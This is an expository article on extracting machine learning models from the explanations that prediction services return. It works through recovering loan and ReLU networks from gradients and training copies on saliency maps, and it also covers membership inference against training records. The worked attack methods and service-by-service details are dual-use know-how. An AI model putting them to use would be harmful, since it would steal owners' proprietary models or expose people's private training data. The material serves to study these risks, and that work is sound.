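# Reconstructing machine learning models from the explanations they return

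## Prediction services, their explanations, and what counts as a copy

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a machine learning model by someone who cannot look inside it. The outsider sends the model inputs, collects what it returns, and uses the results to build a second model that behaves like the first. Predictions alone can be enough, though this may take a very large number of requests. Some services also attach an explanation to each prediction, such as a picture of the pixels that mattered or a list of how much each feature contributed. These explanations are meant to show customers something of how the model works, but that information can also be used to build a copy. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) collected 25 studies that use explanations to attack a model or the data behind it, 13 of them on extraction. They concluded that no family of explanation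 is unsafe in every setting. The risk depends on what the service releases, how the outsider gets hold of it, and what the outsider already knows.

A prediction service lets customers query a model through an interface. A customer submits a record, such as a loan application or a medical scan, and receives an answer, while the model's parameters stay on the owner's machines. The model behind the service is the target model, and the model that an outsider builds to imitate it is the copy (papers also use "surrogate" and "substitute").

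### Why owners keep models secret

Model copying is an obvious financial concern for providers. Training takes data, hardware and skilled people, and providers regard both the model and its dataset as intellectual property (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026, *XposedMIA*). Anyone with a good copy can use it in place of the paid service (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020, *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*).

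A lender also worries that applicants will game the model. Someone who knows exactly how the model weighs savings can borrow from a relative for the week of the application, and the model will approve them even though they are no more able to repay. This matters most where the inputs are easy to change and hard to check.

The third reason concerns the people whose records trained the model. In a membership inference attack, an outsider tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. If the model classifies types of cancer, a successful attack may reveal that a named person was a patient. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that some explanations help the attacker. Training tends to push the decision boundary (the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes) away from the training records, and explanations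 computed from the model's derivatives look different near the boundary than far from it. Hamdache and colleagues used explanations to estimate the distance to the boundary and reported success rates of up to 0.95 with one query per person, though the attacker first needs a few dozen records whose membership is already known.

Someone who holds a copy can also probe it without limit or supervision, looking for inputs that cause errors in the original model or for traces of private records. How to weigh these risks against an applicant's interest in knowing why they were refused is a separate question. The law already requires reasons for some decisions, such as refusals of credit in the United States.

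### A small loan model

A lender's model small enough to check by hand makes the rest easier to follow. It has three features (income, debt and savings), each rescaled to a common range:

score = 2 · income − 3 · debt + 6 · savings − 3.9

The lender approves any application with a score of zero or above. The model converts the score into a probability for the "approve" class with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which maps a score of zero to 0.5. An applicant with income 1, debt 1 and savings 0, written (1, 1, 0), scores 2 − 3 + 0 − 3.9 = −4.9. This gives a probability of about 0.007, so the lender refuses the application.

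The lender knows the four numbers in the formula. The outsider knows none of them and has to work from whatever the service returns.

### What a service can return

The least a service can return is a label, which is the predicted class, such as "refused" for the applicant above. A request that returns only a label is called a label query. With two classes, a label query yields at most one bit of information.

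A score is the model's numerical output, here −4.9, or 0.007 as a probability. A label query returns the same refusal for applicants at −4.9 and −0.1, whereas a score query shows that the second was much closer to approval.

A gradient is a list with one entry per feature, each giving the rate at which the model's output f changes as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. Entry i is ∂f/∂xᵢ, and a request that returns the list is a gradient query. A saliency map is a picture or vector showing how strongly each input feature affects the output, and developers usually compute it from the gradient. On a photograph that a model has classified as a cat, the map might highlight the ears and whiskers. One of many variants, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the input and scales the result by the distance travelled. Another multiplies each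 entry of the gradient by the feature's value. Shokri and colleagues point out that this multiplication gives no protection, because the caller supplied the value and can divide by it (unless it is zero).

A counterfactual is an input close to the one submitted that would have received a different decision. Microsoft gives the example of an applicant, Taylor, who would have got the loan with a yearly income $10,000 higher. To find a counterfactual c for an input x, an algorithm typically minimises the sum of two penalties,

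L(f(c), y) + |c − x|

where y is the desired decision. The first term is large when the model does not give c that decision, and the second grows with the distance from x. Some tools return several counterfactuals at once and add a term that rewards variety, so that the applicant has options. "Close" can then become a generous word. Aïvodji and colleagues show a case from US census data in which the model placed a 33-year-old professional below $50,000 a year. One of the alternatives that came back had a doctorate and $33,703 in capital gains.

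A feature attribution is a number for each feature stating its contribution to one prediction. The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME samples inputs around the one in question, fits a simple model (usually linear) to the target's outputs there, and reports that simple model's coefficients. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players. A feature's share is the average change in the prediction when that feature joins each possible combination of the others. With 50 features there are 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion, so working systems approximate the shares. The Amazon Web Services guide *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values* states that the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction made with no features. In a Google Cloud example, a model predicts a tip of about 11.077, compared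 with about 6.184 for the average case. The total bill accounts for 2.540 of the difference, and the remaining features account for the rest.

The order from label to attribution is only roughly an order of detail, because gradients and counterfactuals each give information the other lacks. A gradient gives the model's slope at one point but doesn't locate the decision boundary, while a counterfactual gives a point across the boundary, often just across it, but no slope.

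The usual label for such services, "black box", is too coarse to be much use in an audit. It covers both what an outsider knows about the model's internals and what the interface discloses, which Oksuz and colleagues treat separately. A service can hide every parameter and still answer gradient queries, as in the case Smitha Milli and her co-authors analysed in 2018.

### What commercial services return today

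DataRobot, a company that hosts predictive models for businesses, returns explanations when the caller sets a maximum number of them in the request. In the sample responses in DataRobot's *Prediction Explanations for deployment (Serverless)*, each answer contains the predicted class, the probability of both classes to eight or more decimal places, and the threshold that separates them. For each explained feature, it gives the name, the submitted value and a signed strength. The default method, XEMP, adds a coarse mark, such as "++" or "---". SHAP adds a base value and a remainder covering all the unlisted features, so the total stays exact even when the list is shortened. In the sample, the base value (0.3964), two listed contributions (0.0535 and −0.0490) and the remainder (−0.0897) add up to the returned probability of 0.3112. At full precision, the sum matches the probability to within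 a hundred-millionth.

Amazon SageMaker Clarify returns a prediction and one SHAP value per feature. For a record of four numbers, the sample response in AWS's *Code examples* gives a prediction of 0.0006380207487381 and four attributions, the first being −0.00433456. For text, it gives one attribution per word, with the word's position. Clarify explains every record by default. An owner can restrict explanations to records that meet a condition, such as a prediction above 0.8. But according to AWS's *Invoke the endpoint*, a setting in the caller's request overrides the owner's, so the condition does not control access to explanations. Clarify closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it. AWS's *Clarify availability change* directs everyone else to the open-source SHAP library, which Clarify itself runs on.

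Google is also retiring Vertex Explainable AI, which returns each prediction with an attribution for each feature or, for images, an overlay marking the pixels or regions that contributed most. The product also offers "example-based" explanations, which Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes as the stored examples most similar to the input, typically from the training set. An owner who passes these examples on gives away training records directly. Google Cloud deprecated the product on 16 March 2026, will switch off its interfaces on 16 March 2027, and suggests SHAP and LIME as replacements. Its database product BigQuery ML still returns attributions relative to a baseline, according to Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview*.

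The question remains despite these withdrawals, because a company that moves from Clarify to the SHAP library still computes the same kind of numbers. It also now writes the response format itself, so it chooses which fields to return and how many decimal places to include.

None of the responses above contains a counterfactual. Microsoft generates counterfactuals with DiCE, an open-source package, in a dashboard that developers use to diagnose errors. Aïvodji and colleagues used DiCE to build the service they attacked, so the software for a public counterfactual service exists.

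All of these products return their responses to whoever calls the interface. The caller is often the lender's own software, and the applicant sees only what the lender forwards. Information about the model leaks to outsiders only where they can read the response.

### Three standards for a copy

Whether a copy is any good depends on what its builder wants from it. Accuracy on the task is the share of cases in which the copy gets the true answer, such as whether a borrower in fact repaid. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy and the target give the same label, right or wrong:

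fidelity = (number of inputs in a reference set where copy and target agree) / (size of the reference set)

Suppose a lender has 100 old loans with known outcomes, and its model, the target, predicted 90 of them correctly. Copy A also predicts 90 correctly but makes its ten mistakes on different loans. It disagrees with the target on 20 loans, so its accuracy is 90% but its fidelity is only 80%. Copy B disagrees with the target on two loans, both of which the target predicted correctly, so its accuracy is 88% and its fidelity is 98%.

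A competitor who wants to start lending would choose copy A, while someone who wants to know which applications this lender will approve would choose copy B. Aïvodji and colleagues, following earlier work, call the first aim theft and the second reconnaissance.

Functional equivalence is agreement between copy and target on every possible input. Perfect fidelity on a reference set does not establish it. Imagine that every applicant in the reference set happens to have an income of 0.5, and that a copy of the loan model ignores income altogether:

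score = −3 · debt + 6 · savings − 2.9

At income 0.5 this formula gives the target's score, so the copy's fidelity on the set is 100%. For an applicant with income 1, no debt and savings of 0.4, the target's score is 2 + 2.4 − 3.9 = 0.5, which means approval. The copy's score is 2.4 − 2.9 = −0.5, which means refusal.

Anyone claiming that a copy is equivalent to its target has to say whether the two agree on labels or on scores. Doubling all four numbers in the loan model, for example, doubles every score but changes no decisions. Proving equivalence also requires methods that exploit the structure of one particular type of model. An outsider who only needs accuracy or fidelity can train almost any model on the target's answers.

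All three standards mean little without the query budget, the number of requests the outsider may send. In practice, the budget depends on prices, rate limits and the chance that the service will notice an odd pattern of requests. Published attacks vary widely in how many queries they use. The comparison by Oksuz and colleagues includes one that needs ten gradient queries and another that uses 20 million queries. Requests also differ in how much they reveal. If each request returns a label and a counterfactual, whose own label the outsider also learns, 1,000 requests yield 2,000 labelled inputs, and more if the service returns several counterfactuals at a time.

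An outsider who receives no explanations can still query the model for labels or scores until the query budget runs out. The owner therefore needs to know an explanation's added leakage, which is how much it increases the fidelity of that same outsider's copy, or reduces the number of queries needed, with everything else held fixed. The lender deciding what to send back to the applicant at (1, 1, 0) needs to know how much of the model each kind of output reveals.

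## Recovering a network exactly from its gradients

A single response gives away the whole loan model if it contains both the probability and its gradient. The applicant at (1, 1, 0) has an approval probability p of about 0.0074, and the gradient of p at that point is about (0.0147, −0.0220, 0.0440). Neither looks much like the lender's formula. But the sigmoid function has a simple derivative: a small rise in the score raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. Each entry of the gradient is therefore this factor times the weight wᵢ of the feature:

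∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · wᵢ

Dividing the gradient by p(1 − p), which is about 0.0073, gives the weights 2, −3 and 6. The outsider can also convert the probability back into a score, ln(p / (1 − p)) = −4.9. The weights contribute 2 − 3 + 0 = −1 to this score, so the constant must be −3.9.

After one request, the outsider has a functionally equivalent copy. With probabilities alone, the outsider would need four requests, one for each unknown number. The gap grows with the number of features. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) makes the same calculation for a model with 784 inputs, which takes one request with a gradient or 784 without.

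If the service returned the gradient but not the probability, one request would give only the ratio of the weights, 2 : −3 : 6. An applicant could work out from this ratio that one extra unit of savings makes up for two units of debt, but not where the decision boundary lies.

### Networks with one hidden layer

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so one gradient describes all of it. The slope of a neural network changes from place to place, and the outsider has to find out where. Milli and colleagues solved this problem for networks of the form

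f(x) = w₁ · max(A₁·x, 0) + … + wₕ · max(Aₕ·x, 0)

Each of the h terms is one neuron. The neuron computes a weighted sum of the d inputs, Aᵢ·x, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, an operation known as ReLU (rectified linear unit). The network multiplies each neuron's output by another weight, wᵢ, and adds the results. Milli and her co-authors call this a two-layer network, while others say it has one hidden layer, meaning one layer of neurons between input and output.

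At any input, each neuron is either on (its sum is positive) or off. The neuron's boundary, where its sum is exactly zero, is a straight line if the input has two dimensions and a flat surface if it has more. The boundaries divide the space of inputs into cells. Within a cell the same neurons stay on, so f is linear and its gradient is constant, equal to the sum of wᵢAᵢ over those neurons. Crossing the boundary of neuron i adds wᵢAᵢ to the gradient or subtracts it. An outsider who compares the gradients just before and just after a crossing therefore learns wᵢAᵢ, except for its sign.

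A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show the whole procedure:

f(x) = max(x₁, 0) − 5 · max(0.6·x₁ + 0.8·x₂, 0)

The outsider picks a random starting point and a random direction, say (1, 1) and (1, −3), and sends inputs from the line (1, 1) + t(1, −3). At each value of t, the input is (1 + t, 1 − 3t). Neuron 1 is on when t is above −1. The sum inside neuron 2 works out at 1.4 − 1.8t, so neuron 2 is on when t is below about 0.78. The gradient takes three values along the line:

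| Part of the line | Neurons that are on | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| t below −1 | neuron 2 | (−3, −4) |
| t between −1 and 0.78 | both | (−2, −4) |
| t above 0.78 | neuron 1 | (1, 0) |

The outsider knows none of this at the start and uses binary search to find where the gradient changes. Suppose the search covers t from −5 to 5. The gradient is (−3, −4) at −5 and (−2, −4) at the midpoint, 0, so there must be a boundary between these two points. At −2.5 the gradient is (−3, −4) again, so the boundary lies between −2.5 and 0. Each further request halves the interval, which is less than a thousandth wide after 14 halvings. The jump in the gradient across the boundary is (−2, −4) − (−3, −4) = (1, 0). A new search from this point up to t = 5 finds the change near 0.78, where the jump is (1, 0) − (−2, −4) = (3, 4).

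The true vector of neuron 2 is −5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (−3, −4). The outsider has it with the wrong sign because neuron 2 switched off along the line, which produces the same jump as a neuron with the opposite vector switching on.

To settle the signs, the outsider allows for both versions of each neuron and writes

f(x) = a₁ · max(x₁, 0) + a₂ · max(3x₁ + 4x₂, 0) + b₁ · max(−x₁, 0) + b₂ · max(−3x₁ − 4x₂, 0)

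where each unknown is 1, −1 or 0. Four scores determine the four unknowns. The service returns −6 at (1, 1), −2 at (1, 0), and 0 at both (−1, −1) and (−1, 0). Putting these inputs into the formula gives

a₁ + 7a₂ = −6
a₁ + 3a₂ = −2
b₁ + 7b₂ = 0
b₁ + 3b₂ = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 4a₂ = −4, so a₂ = −1 and a₁ = 1. The other two equations make b₁ and b₂ zero. The copy is max(x₁, 0) − max(3x₁ + 4x₂, 0), which equals the target at every input.

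With h neurons, the outsider needs 2h scores, one at each of h points inside a single cell and one at the negative of each point. All the boundaries pass through the origin, so changing x to −x turns off every neuron that was on and turns on every neuron that was off. The equations then split into two systems, as above. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds suitable points.

The outsider could recover the network even without the scores. The gradient at the left end of the line, (−3, −4), is minus one times (3, 4), with no contribution from (1, 0). Neuron 2 must therefore be on there, with the vector (−3, −4). Similarly, the gradient at the right end shows that neuron 1 is on there, with the vector (1, 0). This shortcut works for every network that meets the conditions of the theorem below, so withholding f does not protect such a network if its owner returns the exact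 gradient.

### How many requests it takes

Milli and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the outsider obtains an exact copy after at most a constant times h log(h/δ) queries. This bound does not depend on d, the number of inputs. The outsider can tell if the attempt fails, because one of the h searches ends without finding a change in the gradient.

A random line can be unlucky in two ways. It may cross a neuron's boundary outside the stretch from −l to l that the outsider searches. For any one neuron, the probability of this is at most 2/(πl). The line may also cross two boundaries so close together that a search with resolution ε treats them as one. For any one pair, the probability is at most 3^(4/3) · (ε/c)^(2/3), where c is a number that measures how far the two neurons' vectors are from being parallel. There are h neurons and fewer than h² pairs, so it is enough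 to make l proportional to h/δ and ε proportional to c(δ/h²)^(3/2). Each search then takes about log₂(2l/ε) halvings, and this grows only like log(h/δ). (The published proof sets l = h², which leaves a failure probability of about 2/(πh) however small δ is. Letting l grow with h/δ repairs the step, and the theorem stands.)

Suppose a network has 100 neurons and reads images of 28 by 28 pixels, so that d is 784. If we allow a 1% chance of failure and set c to 0.1, then under these bounds, recovering the 78,400 input weights takes 53 halvings per neuron, or about 5,300 gradient requests. If the images were 56 by 56 pixels, there would be four times as many weights to recover, but the number of requests would stay the same.

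The number of requests in the theorem probably can't be reduced much. The network has dh + h parameters, and a request that returns a gradient and a score yields d + 1 numbers, so the outsider needs about h requests to collect as many numbers as there are parameters. The theorem exceeds this minimum only by a logarithmic factor.

By the same count, an outsider who receives only scores, not gradients, needs at least about dh of them, because each score is a single number. In the version of the method that Milli and her co-authors give for this case, the outsider estimates each gradient by nudging one feature at a time and dividing the change in the score by the size of the nudge. The estimate is exact if the nudges stay within a cell, where f is linear. Each gradient takes about d scores, so the total rises to O(dh log(h/δ)). The paper calls score queries "membership queries", a term unrelated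 to membership inference. Oksuz and colleagues restate the minimum of dh as a figure for label queries, but it was derived by counting real numbers, which a label query does not return.

So scores could eventually supply everything the gradient contains, and the gradient's added leakage is only that it reduces the number of requests needed. That reduction is smaller than a factor of d, however. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, use fewer scores by measuring only the slope along the line while searching, which takes two scores, and working out full gradients only on the two sides of a change. In the example with 784 pixels, this takes roughly 1,700 scores per neuron, compared with 53 gradient requests, so the gradient reduces the number of requests by a factor of about 30.

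### Testing the assumptions

The theorem requires the vectors A₁ to Aₕ to be linearly independent, which means that no neuron's vector is a linear combination of the others. A space with d dimensions can contain at most d such vectors, so the network can have no more neurons than inputs. A lender's network with three features can therefore have at most three neurons. An owner can check the condition by computing the rank of the matrix of input weights, which must equal the number of neurons.

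Without independence, the binary search can break down. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, show this with a "bump" made of three neurons on one input. With numbers filled in, their example is

f(x) = max(x − 0.3, 0) − 2 · max(x − 0.305, 0) + max(x − 0.31, 0)

This function is zero everywhere except for a bump between 0.3 and 0.31. An outsider who searches from 0 to 1 sees a gradient of zero at both ends and in the middle, and so has no reason to prefer either half. To be sure of finding the bump, the outsider must send queries no more than 0.01 apart, about 100 in all, and a bump a tenth as wide would take ten times as many. Gradients help no more than scores, because both are zero outside the bump. Chen and his co-authors conclude that nobody can recover every such network exactly with a bounded number of queries.

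This gives an owner only limited reassurance, because a narrow bump affects few inputs. The same paper gives a method that works on any network with one hidden layer, using scores alone. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of quantities such as d and h. The resulting copy has a small average squared error over normally distributed inputs. It may not be functionally equivalent to the original, but a competitor doesn't need functional equivalence to start lending.

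Daniely and Granot show that the exceptions are also rare, at least mathematically. Their method recovers a network with one hidden layer exactly, whatever the number of neurons, unless the weights fall in a set of measure zero, which random weights do with probability zero. The method does not need the correct sign for each neuron. Since max(z, 0) = max(−z, 0) + z, a wrong guess causes only a linear error. These errors add up to one linear function, which an outsider can measure and include in the copy.

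A measure-zero set of exceptions can still matter in practice, because an outsider sees gradients only to finite precision. Daniely and Granot guarantee polynomial time if someone first shifts each weight by a random amount of up to 2^(−d), where d is the number of inputs. The shifts make the slopes on the two sides of a bump slightly different, so a binary search can tell them apart. With 784 inputs, the shifts are around 10^(−236), and no real service returns that many digits. This is the worst case, and the weights of a trained network may be much further from the exceptions.

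Milli and her co-authors assume exact arithmetic too. Their search checks whether two gradients are identical, so any random noise in the responses would make every comparison show a change. Even without noise, 53 halvings use up the 53 binary digits of an ordinary double-precision number. Most boundaries, though, lie much further apart than the bounds allow for. The outsider may also not need a high-precision copy. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) reports that, in tests on digit classifiers using only scores, refining the recovered weights took up to 33 times as long as recovering them, and that the attack could skip this step.

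Rounding gives little protection, at least for the loan model. If the lender rounds everything to two decimals, the service returns 0.01 and (0.01, −0.02, 0.04) at (1, 1, 0), from which the outsider computes weights of 1.01, −2.02 and 4.04 and a constant of −3.59. These estimates are poor because the model is nearly certain at this point, which makes the gradient so small that rounding distorts it badly. But the outsider can use them to estimate that an applicant with no income or debt would be on the boundary with savings of about 0.89. A request for that applicant returns 0.81 and (0.31, −0.46, 0.93), which gives weights of 2.01, −2.99 and 6.04 and a constant of −3.93, all within about 1% of the true values.

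The assumption that the network has no bias terms matters less. A bias is a constant inside a neuron's sum, and it moves the neuron's boundary away from the origin. The search for jumps in the gradient still works with biases. The sign step fails because x and −x can now be on the same side of a boundary, but Daniely and Granot's method allows for biases.

The theorem also assumes that the service returns the gradient of f itself. If it returns the gradient of a sigmoid probability p instead, the outsider can divide by p(1 − p) to recover the gradient of f, as in the loan model. Some saliency maps do more damage because they show only the size of each entry, without its sign. In the two-neuron example, the gradients (−2, −4) and (1, 0) would then appear as (2, 4) and (1, 0). The jump between them would be (−1, −4) instead of (3, 4), so the outsider would add a neuron that does not exist.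 Averaging gradients over nearby inputs, as the SmoothGrad method does, also prevents exact recovery, since the averages mix several cells. But the averaging gave no practical protection when Milli and her co-authors trained copies on such maps.

Finally, the outsider must be able to send any input. The search above began at t = −5, the point (−4, 16), and the sign step used negative inputs. A loan form that rejects negative debt would block both requests. Daniely and Granot prove a version for inputs with no negative entries, where the search needs up to d times as many scores. The copy then has to match the target only on inputs the service accepts, which is all most outsiders want.

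### Deeper networks

Milli and colleagues left open whether their result extends to networks with two hidden layers, and whether roughly kh queries are enough for k layers of h neurons each. So far, exact recovery has been proved possible for many networks with two hidden layers, but no method can work for all of them. Later theorists have worked mostly with scores, and none of the papers discussed here proves a bound for gradient queries on deeper networks.

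With a second hidden layer, the function still consists of linear pieces, and its gradient still jumps at the boundaries between them. But a neuron in the second hidden layer takes its inputs from the first, so its boundary bends wherever a first-layer neuron switches on or off. The jump at such a boundary combines the vectors of only those first-layer neurons that are on, so the outsider can learn only some of the second-layer neuron's weights from it. The outsider also has to work out which layer each boundary belongs to.

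Daniely and Granot overcome these difficulties in polynomial time, using scores alone, under two main conditions. The first hidden layer must have no more neurons than there are inputs, and the output must respond to every neuron in that layer at every point. Otherwise, parts of a first-layer boundary would produce no jump, and the outsider could not detect them. Most networks meet the second condition if the second layer has at least 3.5 times as many neurons as the first. The outsider picks out the first-layer neurons, recovers them, and treats the rest as a network with one hidden layer. This smaller network's inputs are ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so Daniely and Granot needed the version for non-negative inputs. An outsider with gradients can do everything that one with scores can, so the answer to the first question is yes for these networks. The second question remains open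 even for them, since the theorem guarantees only that the number of queries is polynomial.

For ReLU networks in general, the answer to the second question is no. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) proves that the number of scores needed to approximate every such network closely at every input grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The proof again uses bumps, because a network of modest size with two or more hidden layers can be zero everywhere except in one tiny box. If the box is a tenth as wide as the range of each input, it has 10^d possible positions for d inputs, and the outsider may have to try nearly all of them. For 15 inputs, seven layers and weights of up to 2, an accuracy of 1/1024 takes more requests than there are atoms in the universe. The theorem is about scores, but the gradient is also zero outside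 the box, so gradient queries have the same problem.

An outsider who accepts a small average error can ignore such boxes, and the remaining difficulty is computational. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) shows that beyond a certain fixed depth, which is still unknown, no polynomial-time method can learn every ReLU network from scores, even approximately, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The result extends to gradients, because anyone with scores can compute a gradient from d + 1 of them. It doesn't protect any particular model, though. The proof relies on networks that imitate functions built to look random, and a model trained on repayment records is unlikely to resemble one.

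For networks with more than two hidden layers, the positive results need stronger assumptions or don't fully account for the number of queries. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that a method based on boundaries recovers networks of any depth, given an assumption about their linear pieces. When all the layers have the same width, the expected number of queries for the first layer is only slightly above the number of parameters. For deeper layers, it depends on how the boundaries intersect. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Overparameterization* that this work does not establish efficient end-to-end recovery. They prove such a guarantee, but for networks that raise each sum to an even power instead of applying ReLU and that have no negative weights after the first layer. Their outsider also starts from scores and computes exact gradients from them. The number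 of queries grows roughly as d^(L²) for d inputs and L layers, so with ten inputs and three layers the leading term is already a billion.

In practice, attacks have recovered deeper networks than the proofs cover. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that earlier attacks using the model's scores had recovered at most three layers, and that one of them ran for more than 36 hours without recovering the fourth. One obstacle is that, to recover all the weights of a neuron in a deep layer, an attacker must find enough boundary points that every neuron in the previous layer is active at one or more of them. A revised version of *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) credits a 2025 method with recovering 95% of the weights in each layer of a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, but says that very deep networks remain difficult.

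## Training a copy on saliency maps

Exact recovery becomes impractical on deep networks, but an outsider can still train a close imitation. The usual method is to submit many inputs, collect the scores, and train a new network to match them. If the service also returns gradients, the outsider can train the copy to match those as well. When Milli and colleagues tried this on six image classifiers, the gradients cut the number of requests by a factor of about 1,000 for the simplest network and about 10 for the two deepest.

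### Matching outputs and gradients together

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from its goal. For a target f and a copy f̂, the loss at an input x is

‖∇f(x) − ∇f̂(x)‖² + λ · (cross-entropy between f(x) and f̂(x))

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two gradients. Cross-entropy measures the mismatch between the copy's class probabilities and the target's, and it is smallest when they are equal. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

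The loan model shows why the outsider wants both the output term and the gradient term. Suppose the service returns the score of the applicant at (1, 1, 0), which is −4.9, and the gradient of the score, (2, −3, 6). A copy that gives every applicant −4.9 matches the returned score, and only the gradient term penalises it, by 2² + 3² + 6² = 49. A copy with the right weights but a constant of zero matches the gradient everywhere, so only the output term can correct the constant. Without that correction, the copy gives an applicant with income 1, no debt and no savings a score of 2 and approves them, while the target's score is −1.9.

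*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) generalizes the objective to allow any kind of explanation in place of the gradient and any measure of distance in place of the squared difference. The outsider then needs an explanation method for the copy, to compare its explanations with the ones the service returned.

### Six image classifiers

Milli and her co-authors trained three targets on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and three on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The targets learned from 50,000 labelled digits or 40,000 labelled photographs. The outsider picked queries at random from 10,000 other, unlabelled images and trained a copy with the same architecture as the target. The researchers then measured the copy's accuracy on another 10,000 images.

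| Target | Images | Reduction in requests due to gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network | MNIST | about 1,000 times |
| Two-layer network | MNIST | about 100 times |
| Convolutional network | MNIST | about 100 times |
| Convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | at least 100 times |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | about 10 times |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | about 10 times |

The copy of the convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image, reached 95% accuracy on MNIST after 10 requests with gradients and 1,000 without. On CIFAR-10, the same architecture took 100 requests with gradients and 10,000 without. The CIFAR-10 photographs required ten times as many requests in both cases, but gradients still reduced the number by a factor of about 100. Milli and colleagues infer that the relative reduction depends on the complexity of the model, and the absolute number of requests on the difficulty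 of the task.

The outsider without gradients received scores, meaning the probability of every class. Later papers often describe this baseline as "labels", as Oksuz and colleagues do when they write of 1,000 label queries. An outsider who received only labels would probably need more than 1,000, so adding gradients and scores to a label-only service could save more queries than the table suggests. These experiments did not measure that saving. They also did not test gradients alone, because the outsider with gradients received the scores too.

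The 95% is also accuracy on the task, not fidelity. If the target was right on 99% of the images, for example, both models were right on at least 94%, so fidelity was at least 94%. The comparison for VGG11 and ResNet-18 counts the requests needed to reach 75% accuracy. If the target is right 90% of the time, 75% accuracy guarantees a fidelity of only 65%.

Gradients save much less on the deeper networks, even though they provide far more numbers than the scores do. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 entries (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the gradients for the ten classes contain 3,072 times as many numbers as the ten scores. In a one-layer network, the gradients determine the weights directly, and the saving on MNIST is close to the number of pixels, 784. In a deep network, the gradient can change over very short distances, so the gradient at one photograph probably gives little information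 about the gradient at the next. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) adds that gradients at single images vary widely because of particular or redundant neurons.

In the one-layer result, one request is enough to reconstruct a ten-class network only if the response contains the gradient for every class. A service that returns a map only for the predicted class provides a tenth as many numbers per request, and the experiments do not test this case separately.

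### Unknown architectures and random inputs

An outsider may have to guess the target's architecture. In follow-up experiments, gradients still saved a factor of 100 when the outsider used a two-layer copy for the one-layer MNIST target. With a one-layer copy of the two-layer target, the saving was only tenfold at first. In general, gradients helped more when the copy was more complex than the target, presumably because a simple network cannot reproduce the slopes of a complicated one. An outsider who is unsure can therefore lean towards a larger network, but this rule is not reliable. When ResNet-18 was the target and VGG11 the copy, gradients saved a factor of 10. With the roles reversed, they helped very little, and Milli and colleagues say they don't know which of the two networks to call more complex.

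The outsider may also have no suitable images. Milli and her co-authors repeated the test with random noise as the queries, which lowered the accuracy of both kinds of copy but widened the gap between them. For the convolutional network on MNIST, 10 gradient requests produced a copy with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 score requests produced one with 71%. On CIFAR-10, the same architecture reached 50% with 10 gradient requests and 11% with 10,000 score requests, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Rare training data therefore protects a model less if its owner returns gradients.

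### Using gradients to choose the queries

An outsider without images can make better queries than random noise by training a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. The outsider trains the copy to agree with the target on the generated images, and trains the generator to produce images on which the copy and the target disagree, so that each new batch of queries contains images the copy still gets wrong.

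To train the generator, the outsider has to know how the disagreement changes as each pixel changes. If ℓ is the measure of disagreement between f̂(x) and f(x), the chain rule gives

∇ₓℓ = (∂ℓ/∂f̂) · ∇f̂(x) + (∂ℓ/∂f) · ∇f(x)

The outsider owns the copy and can compute everything here except ∇f(x), the gradient of the target. The DFME attack, from WPI's *Data-Free Model Extraction*, estimates this gradient from the differences between scores at neighbouring images. *MEGEX* (Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, 2022) takes it from the saliency map instead. If the map is the raw gradient, the generator receives the same training signal as it would if the outsider had the target's weights. MEGEX still trains the copy on scores alone and uses the gradient only to choose the next queries.

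Their main test used a ResNet-34 target with 95.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 copy and a budget of 20 million queries. With raw gradients, the copy reached high accuracy early, about as fast as when the outsider had full access to the target. According to figures Oksuz and colleagues give from a later version of the work, DFME reached 81.13% accuracy after 20 million queries, while MEGEX reached that level after 2.5 million and 91.61% after 20 million.

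This reduces the number of requests by a factor of eight, close to the tenfold reduction for ResNet-18 above, although the two attacks use the gradient differently. The reduction is far smaller than the factor of 3,072 that the number of pixel values might suggest, because DFME needs only a rough estimate of the gradient. Many services would still notice a customer who sent 2.5 million images, especially as the generator produces patterns on which the two models disagree and isn't trained to make them look like photographs.

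On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, every method reached a similar final accuracy, with DFME only slightly behind. Even a method in which the outsider never trained the generator did about as well as the rest. According to the paper, it's unclear whether the explanations contributed anything there. High accuracy on SVHN is therefore poor evidence that a saliency map leaked the model.

### How much of the gradient survives processing

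Services that return saliency maps usually process the gradient first to make the picture easier to read. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient over versions of the image with random noise added. When Milli and colleagues trained copies on SmoothGrad maps, the averaging made practically no difference to the number of requests they needed.

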